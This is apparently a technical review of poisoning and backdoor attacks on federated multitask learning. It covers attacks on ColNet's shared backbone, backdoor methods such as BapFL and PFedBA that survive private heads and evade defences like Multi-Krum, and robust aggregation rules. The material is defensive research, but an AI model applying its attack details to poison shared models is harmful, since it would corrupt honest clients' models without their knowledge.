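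If the dissenter is an honest group with an unusual task, this is the intended result. But A1 could also make its group dissent. If A2 and A3 each sent +1, A1 would need to send −3.8 to bring the group's average to −0.6. That is smaller in magnitude than the fivefold updates in Wang's experiments, though Wang did not combine reversal with scaling.

Most of the damage in this example comes from the averaging. If all six clients had sent +1, the rule would have returned 1.4, because it enlarges an update on which all clients agree. The attack reduces this to 0.12. The plain mean under attack is 0.2, which is hardly better.

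A larger attack exposes a more serious weakness. If A1 sends −6.5, its group's update becomes −1.5 and the mean becomes −0.25. The merged update now serves the honest group worst, so the rule shifts it in that group's favor, from −0.25 to −0.15. The result still has the wrong sign, and the bound prevents any further correction because it limits the distance from the mean. Nothing limits how far an attacker can move the mean itself. The conflict-averse rule is therefore not a robust aggregation rule, and Lu and colleagues did not present it as one or test it against attacks.

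### What each group keeps for itself

A detail of ColNet's algorithm limits how much damage crosses between groups. Each group's leader adds the merged update to the group's new average backbone, which already contains the group's own update. The two groups therefore end the round with different backbones, which can drift apart over many rounds.

The table applies this to the one-parameter example, with every honest update equal to +1 and c = 0.4.

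| A1 sends | Group A's average update | Merged update | Total change for A2 and A3 | Total change for B1, B2 and B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (honest) | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| −1 (reversed) | 0.33 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 1.93 |
| +5 (fivefold) | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3.33 |

The reversed update cuts the progress of A2 and A3 by almost half and that of group B by a fifth. The fivefold update nearly doubles the change in group A and adds 39% in group B. In both cases, group B is disturbed about two fifths as much as A2 and A3. By this calculation, damage should be weaker in the other group but still reach it.

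The first row also shows that when all the clients agree, each round of ColNet changes the backbone 2.4 times as much as local training did. An attacker therefore needs to add little to this change to make training unstable.

In FedHCA², Lu and colleagues multiply the merged update by a weight that the server learns for each client, a safeguard that ColNet's algorithm lacks. The weight rises when the client's next local training moves its backbone in the same direction as the merged update, and falls when local training moves it back. If a merged update did harm, honest clients' training would tend to undo it, so those clients would take in less of the next one. This might slow an attack, but the weight adjusts only after clients have received the first harmful update.

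### One attacker among six

Wang attacked both versions of the six-client federation. The label-heterogeneity version (animals and vehicles) used CIFAR-10, and the task-heterogeneity version (face attributes and landmarks) used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The attacker, A1, was always the first animal classifier on CIFAR-10 and the first attribute classifier on CelebA. Wang ran each attack once on each dataset and compared it with a run without an attacker.

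The table shows the changes for the honest clients. The first three columns give the change in F1 unless marked otherwise. The last column gives the change in the landmark clients' squared error, where an increase means worse performance.

| A1's attack | Animals (A2, A3) | Vehicles (B1–B3) | Attributes (A2, A3) | Landmarks (B1–B3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | +0.3% | +0.5% | about 0 | within 3% |
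| Sign flipping | −9% | loss −8% to +3% | −8% | under 0.5% |
| Fivefold scaling | −6.5% | about 1% either way | −12% | +4% to +6% |

**Data poisoning** did little harm to the honest clients. Training on random labels ruined A1's own model on both datasets. On CelebA, its F1 score fell from 0.591 to 0.139, while A2's rose slightly from 0.599 to 0.602. The private head probably absorbed much of the damage, since A1's wrong labels could affect its backbone only through its head, which A2 and A3 never received.

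Wang also tested two more selective attacks. A1 relabelled every cat as a dog in one and inverted the label for smiling in the other. The honest clients again showed little change, but the measurements could easily have missed the intended harm. The F1 score for faces covers 40 attributes, and even A1, which trained on the inverted smile labels, lost only 0.012. If A2 had become somewhat worse at recognising smiles, the score would hardly have moved.

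A third kind of data poisoning put a mosaic patch on all of A1's training images. A patch covering 9% of the image had almost no effect on honest clients. A patch covering 64% lowered A1's own F1 by 31% on CelebA and 18% on CIFAR-10, but the F1 of honest clients in its group changed by less than 3% on CelebA and rose by about 2% on CIFAR-10. Wang presents this as a backdoor attack, but it was poorly suited to planting a backdoor because the labels stayed correct and every image carried a patch, so the model had no reason to link the patch with a particular answer. The thesis also gives no attack success rate. The result is therefore not evidence about backdoors built to survive private heads.

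**Attacks on the update** did harm the other members of A1's group. Under sign flipping, the F1 scores of the two honest animal classifiers fell by 9.3% and 8.6%, while A1's own score fell only somewhat more, by 13.5%. Under fivefold scaling, A1's performance fell by 77% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on CelebA, far more than that of the honest clients.

These losses are large compared with what the clients gain from taking part. The next table compares the honest clients' approximate F1 scores, calculated from Wang's percentages, with the averages that Feng and colleagues measured for clients training alone.

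| Honest clients | No attack | Sign flipping | Fivefold scaling | Training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Face attributes | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Sign flipping cancelled all the benefit of federation for the animal classifiers. Both attacks made the attribute classifiers perform worse than if they had been trained alone. The figures for training alone come from separate runs and include all three clients in each group, so small differences in the table mean little.

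In the ColNet paper, Feng and colleagues report results for random labels, scaling and two other attacks, but not for sign flipping. They judge robustness by the harm to honest clients, and conclude that ColNet strongly resists label noise and modest manipulation but is vulnerable to a client that amplifies its influence. The sign-flipping results suggest a less favourable conclusion, because A1 did not enlarge its update in that attack.

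### Harm or chance?

Each attack was run only once, so some of the measured changes must be due to chance. When A1 trained on random labels, the losses of the three vehicle classifiers changed by +15%, −13% and −22%. The attack is unlikely to have lowered two of the losses by that much. More likely, the loss varies this much between runs because training involves random choices.

Wang often summarises such results by averaging the absolute changes. For the vehicle classifiers, the average is 16% under random labels and 4% under sign flipping. Neither figure measures harm, since an improvement counts as much as a deterioration.

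The F1 scores are steadier, but they vary too. The animal classifiers averaged 0.769 in the main ColNet experiments and 0.746 in Wang's run without an attacker, a difference of 3%. In another of Wang's attacks, the two honest animal classifiers improved by about 5%. The 6.5% drop from fivefold scaling on CIFAR-10 is therefore only slightly larger than what chance might produce. The 9% drop from sign flipping is more convincing, because both honest clients' loss, precision and recall also worsened. The results are clearest for face attributes, where the clients' scores changed by less than 3% under all the data poisoning attacks, but by 8% under sign flipping and 12% under scaling.

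The same uncertainty affects the evidence that the other task was safe. Under fivefold scaling, the landmark loss rose by 4% to 6%. This may be chance, since the loss moved by 10% or more in other runs with no consistent direction. But if the rise is real, even 4% would more than cancel the benefit that landmark clients get from the exchange between groups. Their loss was 5.39 with averaging only within their own group, and adding the exchange reduced it to 5.30, an improvement of less than 2%.

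### The attack called AT2FL

One of the attacks in the thesis and the ColNet paper is called AT2FL but has little in common with the original, which relies on the targets' data and the relationship matrix. Wang's version computes how A1's *own* loss depends on each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly to raise this loss, and trains on the shifted images with their correct labels.

Training on such images is also a common way to make a model less sensitive to small disturbances, so it is not obvious why it should harm other clients. On CIFAR-10, A1's F1 score fell by 12%, while the honest animal classifiers improved by about 5%. On CelebA, A1's score fell by 7%, and the honest attribute classifiers changed by about 2%. Wang attributes the improvements to the measures that kept training stable, but they could equally be due to chance or the altered images.

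Wang nevertheless calls this the most disruptive of the three attacks on the model, because training broke down when the attack used the strength given by Sun and colleagues. The version that completed 15 rounds altered only the first eight batches of images and shifted pixels very little. Its results show only that a weak disturbance of the inputs did not spread, not how an attack aimed at B1 through the shared backbone would perform.

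### When training collapses

Wang chose a scaling factor of five because larger ones stopped the experiment. Training failed in round 9 with a factor of eight and in round 6 with a factor of ten. The backbone then contained invalid numerical values.

A1, one of six clients, stopped training for everyone, including the group with the other task, by multiplying its update by eight. Invalid numbers in one group's update make the mean invalid, and the leaders then pass the invalid numbers to both groups. Wang interprets this as a strength, writing that the system "resists extreme boosts by halting training", but for the honest clients it is the worst result of any attack A1 carried out on its own update.

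The collapse also changes how to interpret the measured isolation between tasks, because the tables include only attacks weak enough for training to finish. Damage from those attacks stayed mostly within A1's group, but a slightly stronger attack of the same kind affected all six clients. Each client could avoid the crudest version by rejecting invalid numbers and limiting the length of the updates it accepts. Wang did not test such limits as a defence.

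Some of the fragility comes from the aggregation rule rather than the attacker. *Dynamic Task Clustering and Aggregation for Decentralized Federated Multitask Learning* (Chen, 2026), a later thesis from the same research group, reports numerical instability in conflict-averse aggregation even without malicious clients. The first runs on CIFAR-10 failed, and the problem returned on a collection of indoor scenes. Chen eventually added a five-layer protection mechanism. A much weaker attack may be enough to stop a system that is already close to collapse.

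### Tampering with the merged update

In the last attack, Wang enlarged the merged update produced by the conflict-averse rule before the clients received it. On CIFAR-10, F1 fell by about 26% for the animal group and 20% for the vehicle group. In absolute terms, Feng and colleagues report a mean drop of about 0.18 for both the honest animal classifiers and the vehicle classifiers. The vehicle classifiers scored about 0.72 after the attack, compared with 0.84 when they trained alone.

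The damage on CelebA was milder. The attribute classifiers lost about 10% of their F1 score, which again left them worse than classifiers trained alone. The landmark loss rose 5% to 7%, reaching about 5.7, which is still better than the 6.05 these clients reached without sharing.

The strength of the attack is unclear because Wang's thesis describes the merged update as doubled in its formula and conclusions but tripled in its discussion of the results. In the one-parameter example, with everyone honest, doubling the merged update would raise the total change from 2.4 to 3.8, and tripling it would raise it to 5.2. A code sample in the thesis instead replaces the update with random noise, although Wang notes that the printed code is not the final implementation. The experiment shows that enlarging the merged update harms both groups, but not how much enlargement is needed.

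The aggregation step was fragile here too. Multiplying the merged update by about five or more made training collapse, as did reversing it or adding noise to it. Halving the update sometimes caused a collapse sooner than moderately increasing it did, which is hard to explain by the strength of the attack alone.

Wang concludes that the aggregation step is a single point of failure. That would be true if one server merged everyone's updates, but ColNet has a leader in each group. If A1 were leader, it could enlarge the merged update only for A2 and A3, and only in every third round. The uniform damage suggests that Wang's attack altered the merged update for both groups, which A1 could not do as leader of one.

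A1 could use its role as leader in other ways that the experiment did not test. It could send the other leader a false group update instead of the average of its group's three clients, which would raise its influence on the exchange from a sixth to a half. It could also send A2 and A3 any backbone it liked.

How long A1 keeps that power depends on how the next leader is chosen. In the January 2025 version, the current leader picks its successor, supposedly at random. A malicious leader could pick an accomplice every time, and the other clients could not tell this from chance. The October version rotates the role in a fixed order, which the other clients can check.

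The honest clients could also check much of the leader's work. In these experiments every client received all six backbones, so if the clients agreed on the groups, A2 could calculate both group averages and the merged update itself, without trusting a leader. This would remove the leader's extra power, though A1 could still send a harmful backbone. In a larger federation where clients exchange models with only a few neighbours, they would lack the data for this check.

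### Why the other task was spared

A malicious group can sway the conflict-averse rule, and according to the arithmetic, some damage should reach the other task. But in the runs that finished, attacks on A1's own data or update had no clear effect on that task. Several features of the experiments may explain why the results differ from the prediction.

The most important reason for the isolation may be that each group keeps its own update in full. In the example with updates of +1 and −0.6, the honest group's backbone still moves by 1 + 0.12 = 1.12 in its own direction, even though the merged update is close to zero. A1 can remove most of that group's benefit from sharing, but needs a much larger update to push it backwards. This explanation relies on the algorithm in the ColNet paper. Wang's pseudocode for the tampering attack instead adds the merged update to the *previous* backbone, which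 would give both groups the same change. If the experiments worked that way, the isolation must have another cause.

The private layers are a second possible cause. Most of the network's parameters are in the head, so clients can adapt to a somewhat damaged backbone. Sharing less might contain attacks better, but it also reduces the benefit of sharing. When Feng and colleagues made two residual blocks private instead of one, the animal classifiers' average F1 fell from 0.769 to 0.716, and the landmark loss rose from 5.30 to 5.83. This lowered the animal classifiers' performance about as much as A1's attacks did. Wang ran the attacks only with one private block.

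The clients also trained on their own data once more between the last exchange and the test, which could have repaired the honest clients' backbones. The scores are realistic for clients that always fine-tune a model before using it, but they probably understate the damage in the backbone the clients had just received. A new client with few examples would depend more on that backbone and might fare worse.

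Finally, Wang always put the attacker, A1, in the animal group. Wang argues in the thesis that this does not limit the results because the clients and tasks are interchangeable, but the groups gain very different amounts from each other. Compared with averaging only within groups, ColNet raised the animal classifiers' F1 from 0.679 to 0.769, and the vehicle classifiers' from 0.856 to only 0.877. The experiment therefore measured damage to the vehicle classifiers, which seem to depend much less on the exchange. A malicious vehicle classifier might do more harm to the animal classifiers than any of the six-client experiments showed.

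## Backdoors that survive private heads

Honest clients could have noticed the attacks on ColNet because their scores fell, but a backdoor causes no such drop. Wang's trigger experiments did not show whether a backdoor can pass through a shared backbone into a model with a private head. The evidence on this comes from personalised federated learning, where all clients do the same kind of task on different data.

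### Why a private head might protect a client

In FedPer and FedRep, a malicious client can influence other clients only through the shared backbone. But a backdoor has to connect a trigger to an output, and the last part of that connection is in each client's private head.

Suppose client A1 wants every photograph with a mosaic patch to count as smiling. The backbone passes two features to the head: s, which is 1 for a visible smile and 0 otherwise, and p, which is 1 if the picture has a patch. The head computes

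score = a·s + b·p − 1

and a positive score means "smiling". A1 labels its patched photographs as smiling, trains on them and ends up with, say, a = 2 and b = 4. An unsmiling face with a patch then scores 3.

Client A2 has no patched photographs, so p is always 0 in its data. Gradient descent adjusts a weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies, so b never moves from its starting value. If that value is close to 0, A2's backbone still detects the patch, but the detection barely affects the head's output, and the same patched face scores about −1.

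This protection depends on the trigger having features separate from those of a real smile. It also depends on A2's clean training not strengthening the backdoor, and on A2's head differing enough from A1's.

### The evidence for protection

*Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested four backdoor attacks on six personalisation methods in 600 experiments. The data were handwritten characters from 200 clients (the FEMNIST dataset) and CIFAR-10 photographs divided among 100 clients. The triggers were a small grid in the corner of the image (BadNet), a faint cartoon figure blended over the whole image (Blended), a wave pattern, and unusual images such as one airline's planes.

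Methods that share the whole model, such as Ditto, gave little or no protection, while FedRep gave the most. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the Blended attack succeeded on 97.5% of triggered images under FedAvg but on less than 20% under FedRep. FedRep also kept the success rates of the other three attacks below 10%, and the attacks did not reduce clean accuracy.

Qin and colleagues then plotted the features that FedRep's backbone computed for images from the attacker and four honest clients. Most of the triggered images formed a separate cluster, so the backbone had learned the trigger, and the protection had to come from the heads.

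This led to Simple-Tuning, a defence for models that clients have trained without private heads. After training, each client replaces the head with a randomly initialised one and trains it on its own data while keeping the backbone fixed. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for models trained with FedAvg.

| Network and attack | Original model | Old head trained further | New head (Simple-Tuning) |
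|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadNet | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18, Blended | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Small network, BadNet | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| Small network, Blended | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |

Clean accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3 points with the new heads. Further training of the old head achieves almost nothing because, as in the smile example, clean photographs never change the inherited weight of b = 4. Even fine-tuning the whole small network for 50 passes left the success rate unchanged.

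In the ResNet-18 results, the new heads were trained without any triggered images, yet they assigned 39% to 47% of triggered images to the attacker's target class, when about 10% would be expected by chance. Part of the backdoor must therefore have been in the backbone. FedAvg had trained that backbone together with a shared, poisoned head, which may have made its features for triggered images more similar to those for the target class.

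The attacker in these experiments was also weak. A single client altered only its data and took part in every tenth round, and its triggered images made up 0.55% of all the CIFAR-10 training data. That threat is realistic, but the experiments don't show what a client that also controls its own training could do. Qin and colleagues asked whether someone could design an attack that gets past FedRep and Simple-Tuning.

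### Putting the backdoor in the backbone

Within months, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) responded with *BapFL*. In the smile example, their attacker changes the backbone so that a patch raises s to 1, rather than trying to give A2 a harmful value of b. A2's model then gives the unsmiling face with a patch a score of 2 − 1 = 1 and classifies it as smiling. A2's head is clean and works correctly, but the backbone has given it the features of a smile.

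A malicious client running BapFL first trains its whole model on clean images, as an honest client would. It then freezes its head and trains only the backbone on triggered images. Because the head can't adapt to the trigger, the backbone can reduce the error only by giving triggered images the features of the target class. The attacker also adds random noise to its head during training so that these features work with a range of heads, including those of clients whose data it has never seen.

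The experiments used FedPer with 50 clients and three image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues used a parameter α to control how much the clients' data differed. Clients' class proportions differ strongly at α = 0.1 and are fairly similar at α = 3. The older attack in the table multiplies the malicious update by five.

| Data | Older attack, α = 0.5 | BapFL, α = 0.1 | BapFL, α = 0.5 | BapFL, α = 3 |
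|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 37% | 46.8% | 94.2% | 99.96% |
| Fashion-MNIST | about 39% | 35.6% | 80.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 23% | 18.3% | 58.9% | 68.3% |

Clean accuracy did not suffer. On MNIST it was 98.6% under BapFL and 98.5% under each of the older attacks.

Most of the effect came from holding the head fixed. Without the added noise, BapFL still reached 78% on MNIST and 49% on CIFAR-10. A trigger therefore does not need features of its own. If triggered inputs have the features of the target class, an honest client's head will classify them as that class because it has learned to recognise those features.

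The results for different values of α show that private heads still give some protection. When clients had very different class proportions, their heads differed more, and BapFL's success on MNIST was half what it was at α = 0.5. The noise lets the attack work against a wider range of heads, but not all of them.

Two of the 50 clients were malicious, but both took part in every round. Each round had five active clients, so the attackers made up 40% of the participants. A single attacker, a fifth of each round, still achieved a success rate of 90% on MNIST and 54% on CIFAR-10. This is close to A1's share of one client in six. When the attackers were active only every sixteenth round, the success rate dropped sharply, although enlarging their updates restored it to 84% on MNIST.

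Ye and colleagues tested six defences, all on MNIST. Simple-Tuning reduced BapFL's success rate only from 94.2% to 88.7%, which is strong evidence that the backdoor was in the backbone. Fine-tuning the whole model had no effect. Limiting the length of updates cut the rate to 46% but lowered clean accuracy by about three points. Taking the median of the updates cut the rate to 47% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Multi-Krum brought it below 10%, but the attackers raised it to 71% by constraining their updates.

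Keeping more layers private weakened the older attacks. With an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10, sharing six layers instead of seven lowered their success by more than 40 points and clean accuracy by only about one point. BapFL reached its 58.9% with six shared layers, so the extra private layer was not enough to stop it.

### When honest training preserves the backdoor

BapFL uses a fixed trigger and adapts the backbone to it. *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents PFedBA, an attack in which the attacker chooses the trigger as well as adapting the backbone. The goal is a backdoor that remains after honest clients train on their own data.

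Let g be the gradient of an honest client's error on clean data and h the gradient of the backdoor's error, that is, the error in giving triggered inputs the attacker's label. If the honest client takes a small training step of size η against g, the backdoor's error changes by about

−η (g · h)

Honest training weakens the backdoor if g and h point in opposite directions, has little effect on it if they are at right angles, and strengthens it with every step if they point the same way.

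The attackers therefore look for a trigger that brings h as close as possible to g. They cannot see honest clients' data, so they compute both gradients on the malicious clients' data. Before their first attack, they adjust the trigger so that the current model already tends to give the label they want. The model then needs to change less to learn the backdoor, which makes the malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

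Lyu and colleagues tested PFedBA against ten personalisation methods with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and N-BaIoT (network traffic from household devices, some of it produced by malware). The table gives the results for FedRep without defences. In plain poisoning, the malicious clients train on data with a fixed trigger and false labels.

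| Data | Success, plain poisoning | Success, PFedBA | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, PFedBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 29.1% | 93.3% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.8% | 99.4% | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.9% | 99.9% | 78.2% | 77.8% |
| N-BaIoT | 61.0% | 100% | 88.6% | 88.6% |

Defences did little to stop PFedBA. Under FedRep, its success rate stayed between 87% and 100% on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and N-BaIoT against four server-side defences, including Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. When clients tried to remove backdoors from their own models with Neural Cleanse or Neural Attention Distillation, the attack still succeeded 77% to 95% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and N-BaIoT. The assumption that clean local training cannot help a backdoor therefore does not hold for PFedBA.

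Some of this success may come from the trigger alone. Attackers can often find a pattern that fools an unpoisoned model, and the first stage of PFedBA searches for one. But in at least one setting, such a pattern was not enough. When Lyu and colleagues kept the first stage but left out gradient matching, success under FedRep on Fashion-MNIST fell from at least 87% to below 27% against two of the server-side defences.

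The results for plain poisoning are almost as damaging to the argument that private heads protect against backdoors, because this attack isn't designed to get around them. It reached 59.8% on CIFAR-10 under FedRep, while Qin and colleagues had found less than 20%. The new experiments averaged one malicious client per round instead of one every ten rounds. They also used an 8 by 8 pixel trigger in the centre of the image, much larger than BadNet's 3 by 3 grid in the corner.

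The number of attackers cannot be the whole explanation. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, two of the five clients in every round were malicious, yet data poisoning alone succeeded on only 14% of triggered MNIST images. The trigger's form, the network and the distribution of the data may all matter, but no experiment varied them one at a time. A low success rate with one simple trigger is therefore weak evidence that private heads are safe.

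### Successors from 2025 and 2026

In *Bad-PFL*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe that hand-designed triggers struggle to survive in personalised models, so they use natural features of the data instead. They train the trigger and the model to reinforce each other, and report that this outperformed earlier attacks on three datasets, even with defences in place. The principle, which combines those of BapFL and PFedBA, is that honest clients' training will preserve a feature they need for their own task.

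*DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) hides the trigger in an image's frequencies. It puts noise in place of part of the component that carries the image's average brightness. With ten malicious clients out of 100, the attack succeeded on 96.8% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and on every triggered traffic sign in another dataset. Accuracy on images without the trigger was close to that under the other attacks.

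These figures come from the main experiments, which used FedBN and so did not test private heads. FedBN clients share the whole model, including the head, except for their normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. In the same setting, Bad-PFL reached 91.6% on CIFAR-10 and the old BadNet trigger reached 94.9%, so a more elaborate attack had little defence to overcome. Qin and colleagues found that FedBN kept all four of their attacks below 20% with ResNet-18. That protection evidently depends on the conditions of the attack, and Ye and colleagues also describe it as negligible.

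In other designs, the attacker can also reach the personal part of the model. Some systems use a hypernetwork, a network on the server that generates each client's model. *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* describes an attack that transfers a backdoor through the hypernetwork to all the legitimate clients' models. The argument that private heads protect clients does not apply here, because each client's personal parameters come from a jointly trained network.

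*Let's Focus* (Arazzi, Nocera and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse of FedPer. The server trains the backbone in advance and freezes it, and the clients jointly train the classification layers. Because a frozen backbone has never learned to detect an unfamiliar patch, the attackers build the trigger from compressed features of the target class and place it where the network's attention is highest. The attack succeeded on over 80% of triggered images on average, so freezing the backbone does not prevent this attack if the clients share the head. Keeping the heads private as well would leave attackers nothing to poison during training, but the clients would then learn nothing from each other.

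### Which clients are hit

An average success rate can hide large differences between clients. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) measured these differences with an attack called CollaPois. The attackers first train one model with a backdoor, and every malicious client then sends updates that pull the shared model towards that model. The experiments used 3,400 clients with handwritten characters and 5,600 with tweets, and at most 1% of the clients were malicious.

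On the handwriting data, Lai and colleagues ranked the honest clients by a score that combined clean accuracy with attack success, then compared each client's class proportions with those of the data the attackers used.

| Honest clients, by rank | Attack success | Similarity to attackers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 98.5% | 0.95 |
| Next 24% | 67.1% | 0.91 |
| Next 25% | 58.2% | 0.90 |
| Bottom half | 31.6% | 0.85 |

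The average across these clients is about 47%, but hardly any of them are close to it. The ranking partly explains why attack success falls, but it doesn't explain why similarity falls too. Clients whose data resembled the attackers' were at greater risk.

CollaPois was tested on FedAvg and on two personalisation methods that do not use FedRep's private heads, so the result is only indirect evidence on whether private heads protect clients. It suggests that the assumption that clients' heads differ may hold for most clients but fail for those most similar to the attacker, which would be A2 and A3 in the six-client federation.

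Lai and colleagues also argue that differences between honest clients make the shared model easier to capture, because their updates point in scattered directions and partly cancel out. For a worst case in which the honest updates oppose the attack, they derive the minimum share of malicious clients needed to move the model towards the backdoor in one round:

(2 − σ² − μ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²)

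Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, in radians, of the angle between an honest update and the line along which the attackers push. Each attacker multiplies its update by a random factor between a and b. With a = 0.9 and b = 1, as in the experiments, and no variation in the angle, the attackers need 32% of the clients at an angle of 60 degrees but less than 3% at 80 degrees, because honest updates almost at right angles to the attack barely counteract it.

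The measured effect was much smaller than one might expect from this formula. Average attack success was 83% with the most diverse data and 80% with the least diverse. Ye and colleagues found a far larger effect in the opposite direction, with BapFL working much better when clients were alike. The two findings are compatible because diversity makes it easier to move the shared part of the model, but with private heads it also makes it harder for one backdoor to work on every client.

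### From different data to different tasks

Both effects should be stronger when clients do different kinds of task. Honest clients' updates may be more scattered, which would make the backbone easier for an attacker to control, while the clients' heads have much less in common. The experiments with BapFL, PFedBA and the later attacks gave every client the same kind of task, classification, so they don't show which effect would outweigh the other.

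These attacks apply most directly to clients in the attacker's own task group. A2 and A3 recognise the same attributes as A1, so their heads must also learn what a smile looks like. If A1 gives patched faces the features of a smile, A2 and A3 are both likely to be vulnerable. A1 has a third of the weight within the group, which is between the one fifth and two fifths that BapFL's attackers had in each round. ColNet's larger private head might reduce the risk, as private layers did against the older attacks.

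A client in another group may not have the target class. Suppose a malicious client training an animal classifier plants a backdoor that gives every patched picture the features of a dog. A vehicle classifier has no output for dogs, so it would assign the picture to one of its own classes. The backdoor would then cause errors on patched pictures, but the attacker, who does not know the vehicle classifier's head, could not control which class it outputs. The BapFL results at α = 0.1 come closest to this case, because some clients there had few or no examples of the target class, though their heads still had an output for it.

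A backdoor can also affect regression tasks, even though they have no classes. Smiling moves the corners of the mouth, so B1's landmark head may well use the smile feature s. If the head places a mouth corner three pixels further out when s is 1, a backbone that sets s to 1 for every patched face will shift that landmark by three pixels on an unsmiling face. A1 would not need to know anything about B1's head or even intend the effect. If B1's head did not use s, the backdoor would not change its predictions.

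PFedBA's mechanism is less likely to carry over. A1 can match the backdoor's gradient to the gradient of its own task, but it can't calculate the gradient of B1's task because it has no landmark labels. Training on landmarks might therefore strengthen the backdoor, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that a backdoor does not need a shared set of labels. *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) cites BADFSS, an attack on federated self-supervised learning, in which clients train a network without labels and then use it for other tasks. The attackers could cause abnormal behaviour in those tasks. This supports the idea that a poisoned backbone can affect a head that did not exist during the attack, though it does not show that one backdoor can produce chosen outputs in several tasks.

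Language models raise a similar question, because clients may share adapters, small sets of parameters added to a large model, and use them for several tasks. The Twitter experiment of Lai and colleagues shows that CollaPois works on text, but its clients all classified sentiment and did not share adapters. If each task has a private head, a poisoned adapter could affect the task in the same way as a poisoned backbone. If all tasks produce text through the same output layer, they have no private heads to protect them.

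Testing these backdoors across tasks requires a different measure, since the attack success rate is undefined for a client without the target class. One could run each honest client's model on the same inputs with and without the trigger and record how often the predicted class changes, or how far the predicted landmarks move. Repeating the test on a federation trained without an attacker would show how much of the change comes from the patch covering part of the face.

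## Robust aggregation of the shared backbone

The attacks on ColNet and the backdoors in shared backbones mostly reached honest clients through the step that combines clients' parameters. Robust aggregation limits how far a minority of arbitrary updates can move the combined result. The server needs only the updates for this, not any data. Researchers designed the best-known rules for ordinary distributed training, where every machine trains the same model on similar data, and only later applied them to backbones that serve different heads.

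Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no fixed weighted sum of updates tolerates even one Byzantine client. Other rules can be compared by their breakdown point, the smallest share of malicious clients that can push the result arbitrarily far. No rule that treats all clients alike can have a breakdown point above one half, because if half the clients were malicious, they could pose as the honest half and the server could not tell the two apart.

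### Four rules and five updates

Suppose the backbone has one parameter, four honest clients send the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a malicious client sends 10. The mean of all five updates is 2.8, nearly three times the honest clients' mean of 1.0.

The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value of each parameter separately. For parameter j and clients 1 to n, the result is

median(x₁ⱼ, x₂ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ)

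In the example it is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the attacker had sent ten million.

The **trimmed mean** sorts the values of each parameter, drops a share β at each end and averages the rest:

(1 / ((1 − 2β)n)) · Σ (remaining values)

With β = 0.2, the trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 10 and returns 1.03. The server has to choose β in advance. If one of the clients that sent 1.0 also turned malicious and sent 10, trimming would remove only one of the two bad values, and the result would be 4.03.

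The **geometric median** is the point v with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

minimise Σₖ αₖ ‖v − wₖ‖

Here αₖ is the weight of client k. With one parameter and equal weights, this is the ordinary median, 1.0. With many parameters there is no formula for it, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates it by repeatedly computing a weighted average in which updates further from the previous estimate count for less. In the example, three steps move the estimate from the mean, 2.8, to 1.53, 1.15 and then 1.07. *FedSECA* (2024) used three steps in its experiments.

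If the weights αₖ are based on the reported numbers of examples, a client that overstates its count brings its own share closer to half of the total weight. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give all clients equal weight in the version of FedAvg used in *BackFed*, their benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, and note that this removes the incentive to exaggerate.

**Krum**, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one client's update and discards all the others. The server first assumes a number f of malicious clients. It then scores each update by its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours,

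s(i) = Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

and returns the update with the lowest score. With n = 5 and f = 1, each update has two neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the malicious one scores 160.21, so Krum returns 1.0. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

Krum needs more than 2f + 2 clients, because otherwise malicious clients can agree on one update and have it selected. Suppose the server sets f to 2, and two of the five clients send exactly 10 while the honest ones send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Krum then scores each update against only its nearest neighbour. The honest updates each score 0.01 and the malicious ones score 0, so Krum returns 10.

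*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, lists how the computation each rule needs grows with the number of clients n and parameters d.

| Rule | When attackers can make it fail completely | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | One malicious client | dn |
| Coordinate-wise median | Half the clients | dn |
| Trimmed mean | More than a share β of the clients | dn log n |
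| Geometric median | Half the total weight | dn × number of steps |
| Krum | n no longer exceeds 2f + 2 | dn² |

At moderate scale, robust aggregation adds little computation time. Dao and colleagues measured 0.33 to 0.44 seconds per aggregation for the four robust rules and 0.35 seconds for the plain average. Krum becomes slow when thousands of clients take part in each round, because the server has to compare every pair of client updates.

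### Below the breakdown point

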